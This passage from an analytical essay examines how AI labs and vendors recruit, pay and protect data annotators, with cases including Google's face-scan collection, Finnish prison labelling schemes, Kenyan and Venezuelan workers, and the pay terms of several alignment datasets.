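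If her account is accurate, the work passed from people who could get out of it to people managers expected to tolerate it. These managers seem to have chosen women for their endurance rather than their judgement, though there can be good reasons to ask women to judge sexual content, since they may notice harms that men miss. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* finds that employers generally have more power over women than over men, possibly because women find it harder to search for other jobs or care more about particular features of a job.

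The evidence for this pattern is thin. Only two of the 17 participants were women, and the account of managers replacing men with women comes mainly from one of them. The pattern is worth looking for in other companies, but this study can't show that labs in general assign their worst red teaming to women.

### What volunteers' testimony leaves out

In the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* by TechEquity and the union AWU-CWA, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. That figure may overstate how common such worries are, because the invitation said the findings would support efforts to build worker power, and people with a grievance had more reason to respond.

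Workers' accounts can also understate the problems. Secrecy agreements keep some people quiet, and workers removed from a platform won't see a survey posted there. Fairwork recruited many of its respondents through the platforms and accepted only people with at least a month's experience, so it missed anyone who had quit or lost their account in their first month. It sampled up to 70 people from each global platform, spread fairly evenly across continents, and says the results aren't representative. Even so, 31% of its respondents had gone unpaid at some point, and 58% said online work was their main source of income.

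Some of the testimony also comes from the same few people. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a former annotator in Nairobi, is the main witness in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), wrote a report for the Data Workers' Inquiry, and is secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. Asia describes annotating pornography for eight hours a day, then working a second job pretending to be an AI companion, and developing insomnia and post-traumatic stress. This account is serious evidence that the work can injure someone, but the article and the report describe the same case.

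One reliable witness is enough to establish that a practice exists. Researchers would need a random sample from the vendors' payroll records, which outsiders can't get, to learn what share of annotators it affects. They would also need to know what other work those annotators could get, because a wage that looks terrible in London may or may not be better than any other job offers where they live.

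### Workers who value the work

Abdi, a Kenyan graduate whom Fairwork interviewed, started on Remotasks after buying a laptop with an educational loan and now gets most of his income from online platforms. He found that the work fitted around his studies, taught him to manage his time and put him in touch with clients around the world. But he objects to one platform's 20% commission and its unexplained account suspensions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* also notes that American data workers value flexible and accessible work, though it is otherwise severely critical of their conditions.

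*The Condition of the Turking Class* (2010) makes an economic case for online work, which lets people in poor countries sell to buyers in rich ones without leaving their families or paying rich-country prices for food and rent. The paper compares this to letting people migrate for work, which can make them enormously better off.

This is a good reason not to protect Hawa by refusing to hire her, but it doesn't justify any particular wage. Abdi can reasonably be glad that the platforms exist and still want a smaller commission. People with other options can also benefit from annotation, and they may value choosing their own hours more than a slightly higher rate. Vulnerability therefore varies a great deal within a country or profession, and a lab can't infer it from the fact that an annotator is Kenyan.

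### Organising

Annotators who can't bargain alone might do better together, but collective bargaining remains rare. Fairwork found no evidence of it on any of the 16 platforms it rated in 2025, although six had recognised workers' right to organise or adopted ways to resolve disputes. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. Koebler describes the association signing up members at an event in a Nairobi park in early 2026.

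In late November 2026, more than a hundred people attended the online launch of Data Workers United, which aims to connect such groups across countries. According to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026), the founders include data workers from Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, the United States and Germany, and two organisations that support them. A philanthropic fund is paying for the initiative. The founders plan to offer training, help with labour disputes, and perhaps hold a world congress in autumn 2027. They take encouragement from works councils at TikTok and two outsourcing companies in Germany, and from the first strikes by content moderators in Spain.

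The new network is too young to have changed anyone's pay. One person at the launch asked how to organise where no community existed yet, since many data workers aren't allowed to talk about their jobs. A worker from Venezuela advised breaking the isolation first by talking to others and collecting information.

An agreed minimum rate is more realistic when employers have monopsony power than in a competitive market. A lab that pays $2.27 an hour for work worth $25 would still gain $5 an hour if it had to pay $20, so it would have a reason to keep hiring. Dube and colleagues suggest that their results may justify the minimum rates some research funders, such as the Russell Sage Foundation, have set for online tasks. But Naidu warns that unless workers can limit the supply of labour, platforms that favour employers will always have an advantage.

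Unlike people who label photographs, Hawa's people can't be replaced with Nepalis or Filipinos, which gives them some bargaining power. They could agree not to judge content about their own group for less than a certain rate. That agreement would be fragile in a camp where many people speak English and hardly anyone has an income, because the vendor would need only a few people willing to accept less.

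## Reported cases of recruiting people with little choice

A vendor that needs only a few members of a scarce group can look for the ones least likely to hold out for better terms. Former workers say that in 2019 a contractor collecting face scans to train Google's face recognition approached homeless people to get more images of dark skin. In Finland, two companies that needed Finnish speakers to label business documents turned to prisoners. Neither case involved alignment data, but both began with a shortage of data from a particular group, which is also why a lab might recruit Hawa. In Kenya and Venezuela, by contrast, requesters hired people with few options mainly because their labor was cheap.

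Four questions are worth asking about each case. Did the requester want better representation? What did recruits know about the work? Could they refuse without losing anything? Were the terms fair?

### Face scans for a $5 gift card

Face recognition has often worked less well on darker skin, partly because the datasets used to build it contained too few Black faces. Kahn (2019) explains in *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* that Google set out to build a more varied dataset because it wanted face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone to work for everyone. Workers from the recruitment firm Randstad collected the face scans.

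In October 2019, the New York Daily News reported that workers collecting data for Google had offered people $5 gift cards in Atlanta, in Los Angeles and on college campuses around the country. Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong*, a reprint from The Atlantic, adds that Google allegedly gave the workers daily quotas, told them to prioritise people with dark skin and encouraged them to approach homeless people. Workers in Los Angeles allegedly had instructions to mention a California law that lets people exchange gift cards for cash.

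Google had a good reason to include dark-skinned people, since a phone has to recognise their faces, but that doesn't explain why homeless people were recruited. Some of the workers told the Daily News that managers at Google had singled out homeless people because they thought few of them would understand the terms and that they were "the least likely to say anything to the media". If so, they were chosen for a reason the Belmont Report had warned against in 1979, when it objected to choosing research subjects because they were easy to manipulate.

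Many recruits did not know what they were selling. The workers called the scan a "selfie game" and asked people to follow a dot on the phone's screen while it recorded their faces. According to Wong (2019), *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color*, former workers also described pressing people to sign the consent form without reading it. The legal text granted the right to use their faces. Students who took part later said they didn't remember hearing Google's name.

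People could refuse fairly easily. Nobody threatened those who walked away, and they lost only the chance of a $5 card, although $5 matters more to someone sleeping on the street. The recruiting was deceptive, but by the usual tests it was not coercive. Being free to refuse was not much use to people who didn't know what they were being asked to do.

It is harder to decide whether $5 was a fair price. If a scan took ten minutes, that was equivalent to $30 an hour, far more than most annotators earn. But people were giving up the use of their faces as well as their time. A fair price would be roughly what an informed person with a steady income would accept, and Google couldn't learn that from people who thought they were playing a game. Route Fifty asks whether companies should pay dark-skinned people more because they are underrepresented in the data. A company that dealt with them honestly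 would have to pay more if few of them would agree once they understood the purpose.

Google could have explained the purpose, recruited Black people who had jobs and homes, and still had its varied dataset. This would not have cost Google much. Paying 1,000 people $50 each costs $45,000 more than giving them $5 cards.

### How strong the evidence against Google is

Google said it was taking the claims seriously and investigating. It said the alleged conduct broke its requirements for volunteer research studies and went against the training it had provided. It temporarily suspended the collection. Kahn reports that Google was investigating Randstad, which did not immediately respond to The Guardian's request for comment.

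Google's statement implies that the workers ignored their training, while the workers said they were following instructions from Google's managers. The allegation about the managers comes from former workers whom the newspapers did not name. They may have had good reasons to stay anonymous, but readers can't check whether they were present when a manager gave the order, or whether they had a grievance.

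The evidence of deception is stronger, because some of the people who agreed to the scans also described it. Even if no manager mentioned homeless people, daily quotas and a preference for dark skin would have given workers a reason to approach whoever was most likely to say yes. A requester can prevent this by deciding in advance where to recruit and checking afterwards that participants understood the form.

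Other companies collected faces without recruiting anyone. Kahn describes how IBM, earlier in 2019, tried to build a more diverse set of a million faces by copying photographs from Flickr and other public websites. It did not ask the people in the photographs for consent, so they had no chance to refuse.

### Why Finnish companies went to prisons

Vainu, a start-up in Helsinki, sells information about businesses to sales teams. Its software extracts the information from news articles and other texts, and Vainu needed people to label examples for it. For instance, someone had to mark whether "Nokia" in a Finnish sentence meant the company, a phone or the town.

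Vainu bought labels on MTurk, but the platform had too few Finnish speakers. Finland's welfare benefits make such badly paid work unattractive. Interns had done some of the labelling, and temporary staff would have cost more, but Vainu mainly wanted many workers available whenever its software needed new examples. Tuomas Rasila, one of its founders, thought of recruiting prisoners, who speak Finnish and have plenty of time.

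The Vainu pilot lasted 15 months and involved a few dozen prisoners. It ended in summer 2020, when new managers at Vainu decided it was not part of the company's core business, although the prison service tried to change their minds. In 2022, Metroc, which sells data on construction projects, started a similar scheme, which the Prison and Probation Service of Finland announced in *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons*. The figures for Vainu's workstations come from Newcomb (2019), *Finland Is Using Inmates to Help a Start-Up Train Its Artificial Intelligence*.

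| | Vainu | Metroc |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 2019 | 2022 |
| Prisons | Helsinki and Turku | Helsinki, Hämeenlinna, Sukeva and Turku |
| Workstations | 10 | 12 |
| Typical question | Does this article talk about a business acquisition? | Does this document include an approved building permit? |
| Use of the labels | Finding information about companies | Finding information about construction projects |

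Finnish speakers were underrepresented on the platforms because most of them had better options. Metroc's founder told Euronews that they were hard to find, which Min, in *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers*, attributes to Finland's high wages and the small number of Finnish speakers, about five million. A company that needs them can raise its pay until ordinary Finns are interested or, as Vainu and Metroc did, find Finns who have no better options. Google's contractor reportedly did something similar when it looked for Black people who were homeless.

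Neither company needed prisoners in particular. Vainu's interns had done the same kind of labelling, and Metroc's staff, including its founder, still do some of it. The work required knowledge of Finnish, not opinions. Whether a document includes a building permit is a factual question, so prisoners' answers should be the same as anyone else's. The Finnish case therefore shows little about how prisoners' values would affect a chatbot, but it does show what can happen when a requester needs workers from a group whose members mostly have better options.

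### Choice and pay inside the prisons

Prisoners on the Metroc scheme first take a short course on construction and AI. One, using the name Robin, told Euronews that the work had taught them what AI is. But a woman with the prison nickname Marmalade wasn't sure what her work was for when she demonstrated it to Wired, in an interview reproduced in HITB's *These Prisoners Are Training AI*. Nobody seems to have hidden the purpose from her, so this is a much smaller failing than the "selfie game". A supervisor could fix it by showing prisoners the finished product.

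According to The Verge, prisoners in Finland generally have to work or take vocational training. They face consequences if they stay in their cells, but they can choose between activities. Labelling earns the same allowance as other prison work, so an inmate who finds it dull can pack screws instead without losing money. Similarly, Hawa could turn down the red teaming if photographs paid equally well.

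Vainu paid the prison service for each task, but prisoners received a fixed daily allowance, so slow or careful workers earned as much as fast ones. A requester who disliked an answer couldn't withhold a prisoner's pay.

Some prisoners had less choice. Puolakka, in *Smart Prison*, describes labelling as intended for prisoners who can't do physical work or work alongside other inmates. For somebody in isolation, the alternative might be no work. Labelling also paid the higher of two allowance levels, which gave prisoners a small reason to prefer it to activities that paid the lower one. Prisoners may also agree in order to please the staff, who control much of their daily lives, even if the staff wouldn't mind a refusal.

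Marmalade earned €1.54 an hour in three-hour shifts, or €4.62 a day. Robin had started on €3 a day. Pia Puolakka, who manages the prison service's digital projects, told Euronews that the pay was fair because it matched the pay for other prison work and because prisoners don't pay for food or housing. A critic in McMaster University's *Long hours and low wages* thinks Finns outside prison would not work for so little.

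Both points can be true, because the allowance that prisoners receive is separate from the fee that the company pays the prison service. Vainu paid the prison service roughly what it would have paid on MTurk, where in late 2020 it was offering workers 36 cents to label a business news article. At that rate, a prisoner who labeled 20 articles in a shift would have brought in $7.20 and still received €4.62.

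Free board is a reason to pay prisoners less than other workers, but not to charge companies less, since the companies don't provide it. Under Wertheimer's standard, the fair fee is what Vainu would have had to pay equally skilled Finns who could choose other work. The service could charge that much and save the difference for prisoners until their release, or spend it on training. It could do this without paying labellers more than prisoners in the carpentry workshop earn. If companies then lost interest, that would suggest they had come for the low price.

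### The case for rehabilitation

The prison service presents the scheme more as a way to build skills than as a source of income. In the Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence*, Puolakka says that labelling develops digital skills, reading comprehension and concentration, which many prisoners lack and need in order to study or find a job. Labelling requires little space or investment, and people serving short sentences can learn it quickly. In a 2019 presentation, now hosted by the Council of Europe, the service argued that labelling was more mentally demanding than many routine prison tasks. Some prisoners went on to complete an online course about AI.

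The evidence that labelling helps with rehabilitation consists mostly of what staff noticed. To show that it helps, the service would need to compare labellers with similar prisoners who did other work, and find out how many in each group later had jobs or reoffended. Reading short texts and answering yes or no for three hours may help someone who struggles to read, but it probably helps good readers less. Robin was "lively and energetic", preferred physical work, and did the labelling to pass the time and earn money.

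Oğuz Alyanak of Fairwork could not comment on the Finnish scheme in particular, but told Euronews that many companies advertise data work as a way to gain useful skills. The Finnish prison service is more credible than a vendor when it says this, because Finnish law makes preparing prisoners for release an aim of imprisonment. It could still be wrong that labelling helps them.

### What the Helsinki researchers found

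Researchers at the University of Helsinki have studied both schemes. For Vainu's scheme, they interviewed company representatives and prison officials. They also had permission to observe the work and interview inmates, but the pandemic closed the prisons to visitors, and Vainu ended the project before they could visit.

The officials and the company both considered the pilot a success. Vainu said the prisoners' labels were better than it had come to expect from MTurk. A prison counsellor described women concentrating silently and asking each other for help with difficult cases. Staff also liked to tell the story of a woman from a small ethnic minority who had never used a computer. She agreed to try labelling, enjoyed reading the news articles and became more comfortable with the laptop.

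The researchers did not think the scheme was straightforwardly exploitative. They stressed that much depended on local circumstances, such as a prison system that treats the loss of liberty as the whole punishment and forbids additional hardship. But they also saw that the hopes for rehabilitation came from professionals speaking on the prisoners' behalf. When Vainu lost interest, the service lost a programme it had put a good deal of effort into, which shows the risk of relying on a company for rehabilitation.

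For the later study, of Metroc's scheme, the researchers planned to talk with prisoners as well. One of the researchers, Tuukka Lehtiniemi, has publicly defended the arrangement. A Human Rights Watch researcher had asked what would stop companies from sending traumatic material to prisoners, and Lehtiniemi replies in *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?* that prison rules would. To Lehtiniemi, these rules seem to protect inmates well from abusive data work, though the scheme's overall effects remain ambiguous.

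This is reassuring about Finland but tells us little about countries with harsher prisons. Alyanak pointed out that close regulation can also make problems harder to see. Euronews could not interview Robin directly, so the prison service passed on the questions, then translated the answers and sent them back. The prison service evidently didn't remove all criticism, but prisoners who know the authorities will read their answers may leave things out.

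Lehtiniemi does not expect prisons to become a large source of Finnish data, because there are too few prisoners and a scheme meant for rehabilitation can't grow to suit companies' needs. In 2026, the Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *Work and studies* still listed training AI as a recent addition to prison work.

The prisons have become more crowded. Rikosseuraamuslaitos' *Suomessa on jo lähes 4000 vankia* (2026), a December press release from Finland's prison and probation service, gives a total of 3,974 prisoners, compared with a daily average of about 2,800 in 2020. Closed prisons are more than 110% full, and staff have less time for each prisoner's rehabilitation. The release does not mention AI work, but if supervisors are too busy to teach, companies can still collect their labels while prisoners get less of the benefit that justified the scheme.

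### Kenya and Venezuela

Because English is widely spoken, a company can choose the country where English speakers cost least. The Living Library, quoting Wired, contrasts the cheap English-speaking labour available in Kenya, Uganda and India with Metroc's need for Finnish speakers. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, similarly compares Metroc with OpenAI, which outsourced labelling to a company in Kenya, where English is common and wages are comparatively low. Workers at that company, Sama, labelled toxic text.

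This case is closer to alignment than the Google and Finnish ones, because labels that mark text as toxic can teach an AI system what to avoid. But OpenAI's motive was to find people who could read English and recognise abuse, not to represent Kenyans, and it could have found such people in other countries. To learn what Kenyans in particular find abusive, it would have had to recruit across Kenya's regions and languages and keep the answers of people who disagreed.

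A warning about offensive content could not have told these workers everything they needed to know, because someone may understand that a job involves descriptions of abuse without knowing how they will feel after reading them for weeks. Consent at the start is therefore not enough. Workers also need to be able to stop later without losing their income, which is difficult if the client wants only toxic text labelled and the worker has no other job to go to.

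OnLabor calls the work traumatising, exploitative and highly underpaid. It reports that workers organised to change their conditions and brought legal cases against local and American companies.

Marmalade's €1.54 an hour was worth $1.67 at the time, not far below the $2 that Privacy International gives as the low end for annotation in Kenya. Kenyan workers have to pay for food and rent out of that. Finnish prisoners also had better protection from harmful material than the Kenyan workers, who were free to leave, because the prison service would not have let a company send prisoners violent or pornographic text.

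Venezuela is a clearer example of companies recruiting people because their labour is cheap. As its economy collapsed, labelling companies found many people there who had an internet connection and badly needed foreign currency. The title of a 2022 MIT Technology Review article by Karen Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández, *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe*, sums up the complaint. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) cites the article. The companies did not cause the collapse, just as the factory owner who finds a stranded man on the beach and offers him a bad job did not strand him, so by Zimmerman's test they did not coerce anyone.

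Even a low wage in dollars may have been the best available to someone who had lost their savings to inflation, which made the work hard to refuse however clearly a company described it. Clients were not paying for a Venezuelan point of view, so they could have paid twice as much and received much the same labels.

### Alignment projects that recruited for representation

None of these four cases involved collecting alignment data for the sake of representation. Some of the research projects described earlier did, and they offered participants much better terms. Kirk and colleagues let participants withdraw their data, Weidinger and colleagues paid at least a living wage, and Kim and colleagues paid people in full even if they stopped early.

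These projects show that a requester can recruit by identity without hiding the purpose or paying as little as possible. They are weaker evidence of what a commercial vendor would do in Hawa's camp. The researchers recruited fairly small numbers of people, most of whom had a computer and some other way to get by, and expected to publish their methods. A vendor with a quota to fill and no plans to publish would be in much the same position as Randstad's workers in Atlanta. The public learned about the Google scans because former workers talked to a newspaper, and annotators with strict secrecy agreements may not feel able to do that.

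## What dataset builders and labs report doing

Researchers who publish a dataset usually describe how they recruited and paid its annotators. These descriptions give some idea of whether a requester can protect annotators at a reasonable cost and still reach underrepresented groups. Three recent projects tried to reach people whom earlier datasets had mostly missed, and offered very different terms.

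Meta's researchers describe Community Alignment, a preference dataset, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Malaysians which chatbot answers they would accept on subjects such as religion, language and work. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had annotators in India, Kenya and Nigeria label 9,600 YouTube comments by whether and how they mentioned gender, then used the labels to test language models.

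| | Community Alignment | Hidden Consensus | GENDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,603 in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 20 Malaysians, four of them from indigenous groups | Nine, three in each country |
| Recruited through | A commercial labelling vendor | An online registration form | Professional networks |
| Pay | $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education | In line with the Malaysian minimum wage; amount not reported | About $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya |
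| Ethics review | Not reported with the collection procedure | No board named | None |
| Right to withdraw | Not reported with the collection procedure | At any time, keeping pay for completed work | Not reported, though annotators could take breaks |
| Control of the data | Meta, which has published it | The researchers; terms of any release not reported | The researchers, who have published it |

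None of the three describes giving annotators a say in who may use their judgements later. Koch and colleagues are unusually frank about the rest. They state that nobody formally reviewed the study's ethics and publish the exact rates, which makes their project easier to criticise than one that discloses less.

### What better pay would have cost

Meta's vendor paid Indian annotators at least $28 an hour, while the GENDIS project paid about $0.55 an hour, assuming an eight-hour day. Koch and colleagues say they followed institutional rates for short-term consultants, which vary by country and seniority.

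Affordability can't explain such low rates. Koch and colleagues say the task took each person 10 to 12 hours, so all nine together earned about $120 at most. Paying everyone $28 an hour would have cost about $3,000. The hours may refer to an earlier batch of 1,000 comments per country, since that number still appears in one of the paper's tables. If so, the final sets of 3,200 would still have cost less than $10,000 at $28 an hour.

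These annotators were probably not desperate. They included people trained in law, engineering and medicine, and some may have taken part because they cared about the subject or knew the researchers. Exploitation is therefore less likely than in Hawa's camp, where a project that copied these rates would be paying people who had no such choice about taking part.

Meta's rates show that a company can buy preference data through a commercial vendor and pay well above the $20 an hour in Hawa's better offer. The paper doesn't report rates by country or whether annotators had to pay fees out of them. All annotators first did ten training tasks. The project later removed more than 350 people who failed quality or performance checks, and the account of data collection doesn't say whether they kept their pay.

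Good pay also didn't make the sample representative. Meta ran a second wave of recruitment aimed at groups that were scarce in the first, but still had trouble finding people with less education. Only 8% of the American annotators had no education beyond secondary school. The vendor set pay partly by education, presumably with higher rates for graduates. That would make sense for expert work, but it's an odd way to collect opinions when graduates are already plentiful. A lab that wants more people who left school early could offer them the higher rate.

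Other obstacles had little to do with pay. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that the vendor's managers could check them. Many annotators over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. Meta could have paid for auditors who read Hindi or Portuguese and for more technical help without weakening anyone's consent.

### Generous terms for people who need them least

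*MedFabric* (2026), a project on detecting fabricated medical claims, paid three Americans with biomedical training $50 an hour "so that participation was not financially coerced". University policies on disadvantaged participants usually address the opposite risk, that high pay will be too hard to refuse. The annotators' training, rather than the rate, protected them, because people with biomedical training generally have other ways to earn a living and so could ignore the recruitment email.

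For *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), three graduate students from the researchers' own group rated chatbot replies without pay. The researchers told them they could stop at any time, but a student may not want to disappoint people they work with every day. Their institution didn't require ethics board approval.

*CommunityBench* (2026) paid three annotators about $15 an hour rather than recruiting members of the online communities it covered. The annotators read a written profile of a community and judged which of two replies suited it better. They could skip, without penalty, anything that made them uncomfortable. The terms were decent, but the annotators were told to set their own views aside, so the communities still had no direct say.

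### Recruiting people and then losing their answers

Chua and colleagues report better consent terms for participants than the other two projects in the table. Participants knew the purpose of the study, could skip any question, and could leave without losing what they had already earned. The researchers also told them there was no single correct answer.

For each of 107 prompts, three people marked each of three chatbot answers as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. A lab that trained a model only on the most popular answer to those prompts would discard another that most raters had also accepted.

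This is weaker evidence of hidden agreement than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, *p*, the chance that a given answer won at least two votes out of three would have been

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.72

and the chance that two or more of the three answers did so would have been

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 0.80

Random voting would have produced almost exactly the reported result, so the participants' written reasons are better evidence that they weren't guessing. For example, some accepted an answer about speaking Malay at a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business habits.

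Chua and colleagues assigned prompts at random, so questions about Sabah, a state on Borneo, could go to three people with no connection to it. They argue that this would make them undercount prompts with several widely accepted answers, so the true share is probably higher than the 79% they found. A lab that recruits indigenous people for their knowledge should send them the questions that require it, or it will take up their time and learn little.

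### Why small panels can't publish everything

Few datasets describe their annotators in detail, but for a small panel there is a good reason to hold some of that detail back.

The GENDIS data includes each annotator's separate labels, and each country's team had two women and one man. If the file gave each annotator's gender, anybody who knew the team could identify the man and see how he labeled 3,200 comments, including ones about feminism and trans people. Koch and colleagues therefore report age, gender and education for each country's team but not for each person. Little is lost, because one Kenyan man's labels wouldn't be enough to learn how Kenyan men judge such comments.

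The researchers handled one annotator's privacy less carefully. The background questionnaire was voluntary, but when one of the three Kenyans didn't complete it, the researchers filled in that person's characteristics from their own knowledge. The person may have forgotten the form, but a questionnaire isn't really voluntary if the researchers will fill it in for anyone who doesn't complete it.

Chua and colleagues' tables list one participant each from the Bajau, Kadazan-Dusun, Kayan and Melanau peoples, one person over 65 and one who works in wildlife conservation. The lists are separate, so a reader can't tell whether the conservationist is also the Melanau participant. Publishing complete profiles beside each person's answers would be much riskier.

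The groups a lab most needs to document are therefore often the ones whose members are easiest to identify. The lab could merge the four peoples into one "indigenous" category, but this would hide the differences that justified recruiting them separately. It could also give the full records only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Recruiting more members of each group would help most, because a description that fits 30 people reveals little about any one of them.

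Some useful facts about annotators, such as the languages they know, can be reported without identifying anyone. The three Nigerian annotators reported knowing English, Hausa and Yoruba, but not Igbo, which appears in about 7% of the Nigerian comments. Koch and colleagues' examples of comments that divided annotators include *nwanyi oma*, Igbo for "good woman". They attribute such splits to real ambiguity about whether a comment praises or stereotypes, but the panel may also have lacked someone who knew how Igbo speakers use the phrase. Annotators agreed that gender came up in 362 comments but reached no majority on how, and 306 of those comments were Nigerian.

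### What requesters know about annotators

Most people who commission annotation never write such detailed accounts, and interviews suggest that many know very little about the annotators they hire. In *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang surveyed 44 machine-learning practitioners and interviewed 16. Most survey respondents thought annotator diversity affected dataset quality, but few used it in recruitment.

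Their reasons were mostly practical. Summarizing the research, Wang (2023) explains that practitioners relied on outside platforms that provided little information about the annotators, and that privacy rules made it hard to ask. Deadlines were short and diverse recruitment cost more. Some practitioners thought their tasks were objective and any trained person should give the same answer, and many treated disagreement as bias to remove. Practitioners also needed to protect annotators from harmful content. That need is a version of the conflict between consent and representation, but it was only one of many obstacles, and several of the others were matters of convenience.

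In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 52 requesters, 38 of whom commissioned work for research and 14 for commercial products. Most had used Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many imagined the workers as "the general public", and one had "no idea" who they were. Requesters rarely wondered who had produced good data, but they blamed poor data on "bad actors".

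The requesters set pay just as loosely. Eleven based it on their local minimum wage, often $12 an hour, and another eleven picked a sum that felt right, such as 50 cents, or a random number. Three divided their budget by the number of tasks. Twelve only roughly guessed how long the work would take, so even a requester who meant to pay the minimum wage could easily have paid less. Many had hardly considered the wage at all, so these requesters don't seem to have deliberately put representation ahead of fairness.

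Requesters' quality checks could remove the people a representative dataset needs. Some requesters took the majority's label as correct and rejected work that differed from it. Others hired only workers whose past approval rate was at least 95%, 98% or 99%. If a worker completed 100 tasks and had three rejected for disagreeing with the majority, she would lose the pay for those three, and her 97% approval rate would exclude her from later tasks that required 98% or 99%.

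Graduate students conducted most of the interviews, largely with people they reached through their own networks, and finished in January 2023. The figures show how a requester can treat people badly without intending to, but not how common these habits are now, particularly at labs that use specialist vendors.

### Why task designers don't warn people

Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, asked 23 people who design crowdwork involving sensitive content how they tell workers about the risks. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in universities. Some wrote explicit warnings, some thought a truthful task description was enough, and some only tagged the task with a keyword such as "toxicity". One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen the worst of the internet.

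Some dataset builders told workers little because they feared that a warning would put people off, slow down the project, or influence answers. For example, an explicit warning might lead annotators to find more hate speech than they otherwise would. Enforcement was also weak. One designer said there "would be no consequences" at their company for failing to inform workers, and ethics boards had classed all the academics' studies as exempt from stricter review.

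One designer decided against pre-screening because they wanted to include marginalised people. Another left a platform's sensitivity filters off to get more "raw" reactions. These are the clearest cases in the interviews of designers giving up protection for the sake of the data. The first designer could have left the task open to everyone and still warned people exactly what was in it, so that they could decide for themselves whether to take part.

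A vendor could warn Hawa that she will read threats and slurs against her people without telling her which chatbot replies the lab thinks are threatening. Several designers believed that prepared workers gave better data, and one had noticed short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly. Nobody in the study had settled this by experiment. A requester could test it quite cheaply by giving half the workers a detailed warning, then comparing who stays and what they write in each group.

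Workers' right to leave was also sometimes weak. One designer told workers that quitting midway would not count against them, but they would lose their pay. Kim and colleagues in South Korea, by contrast, paid red teamers in full if they stopped early. Another designer noticed that the platform's feedback form appeared only at the end, so people who left because the task upset them never saw it. A third added a form that popped up when somebody tried to leave. One designer learned from a worker's message that a task had given the worker post-traumatic stress disorder.

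### Review inside a company

A company can make some decisions for requesters who would otherwise improvise. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and campaign groups, has published five guidelines for commissioning data work. Its *Feedback on PAI's Guidelines and Resources* lists them: paying above the local living wage, running a pilot, choosing suitable workers, giving them verified instructions, and keeping in regular contact.

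DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helped develop these resources and built a review process around them. Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes a process in which researchers fill in a standard application and staff from five teams, including legal and ethics specialists, assess it. Researchers can ask for exceptions if they justify them, but not from the requirements to pay a living wage and to give workers a way to reach them if something goes wrong. Studies in which people are research participants go to an ethics board.

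These rules would have stopped a requester from setting pay at 50 cents because it felt right. Following them takes money and staff time, and Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps* reports that some DeepMind researchers worried about both. There is some sign that the rules had an effect, since Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind later paid their red teamers at least a living wage. But the account comes from the two organisations that designed the process, and it doesn't compare workers' pay or complaints before and after.

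A local living wage is also a modest standard for paying for scarce knowledge. It would let a lab pay Hawa much less than a member of her community who had moved to an expensive city, even though both might recognise the same threats. She couldn't enforce it, because it is DeepMind's policy and not a contract with her. The company would still decide what to ask and what to do with her answers, which is why critics call some forms of participation extractive even when the pay is decent.

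Few other companies seem to have done the same. According to *AI Ethics*, a post in a personal newsletter, Partnership on AI's site listed only Google DeepMind as an adopter. CSR.dk's *The Supply Chain Risk You Didn’t Know About* reports that Partnership on AI and the consultancy BSR, working together, found that good practice among companies was "still nascent".

### Royalties

Karya, an Indian non-profit that grew out of Microsoft's research lab in Bengaluru, pays rural Indians to record and label data in their own languages. Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine in 2023 that it paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. An hour at that rate pays more than a day on the GENDIS project in India. Karya also promises workers a royalty whenever it resells their data.

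Suppose Karya pays a worker $50 for some recordings and $10 more for each resale. For someone like Hawa, these royalties have an advantage over a higher wage because they keep coming even if she turns down the next task. They could therefore make it easier to refuse work, as well as share the gains more fairly.

Karya's hourly rate is more dependable than its royalties. Royalties are worth nothing if no second buyer appears, and nobody would pay Karya for a dataset anyone could download. A lab that publishes its data for the public good would therefore have to pay workers more at the start. Royalties also don't give workers a veto over buyers, so someone could receive a fair share of the income from a surveillance product they would never have agreed to help build.

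### Volunteers

The non-profit research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, organised about 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries for a project called Aya. They wrote and corrected prompts and answers in 65 languages. Shivalika Singh and colleagues described the resulting dataset of about 204,000 examples in 2024, and Cohere released it for anyone to use. Unlike preference data, it mainly contains example answers for a model to imitate, but it shapes the model's behaviour in a similar way.

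Volunteers who don't need the money can stop whenever they like, so their consent is more secure than that of most paid annotators. The project also produced data in languages that commercial vendors had neglected. But contributors give up their time, and groups whose members can't afford to work unpaid are at a disadvantage. In the Chicago blood-sampling study, households in poorer neighbourhoods were much less likely to take part without payment, and a volunteer project could easily miss the same sort of people.

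People can also fairly object to a company building its reputation and products on unpaid work. Open release partly answers this objection, because volunteers' own communities can use the data too. But a start-up in Lagos and a large American lab have very different means of profiting from the same free data. Asking Hawa to volunteer would be worse than offering her $2, because it would remove the worry that money was influencing her by paying her nothing.

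### Māori control of language data

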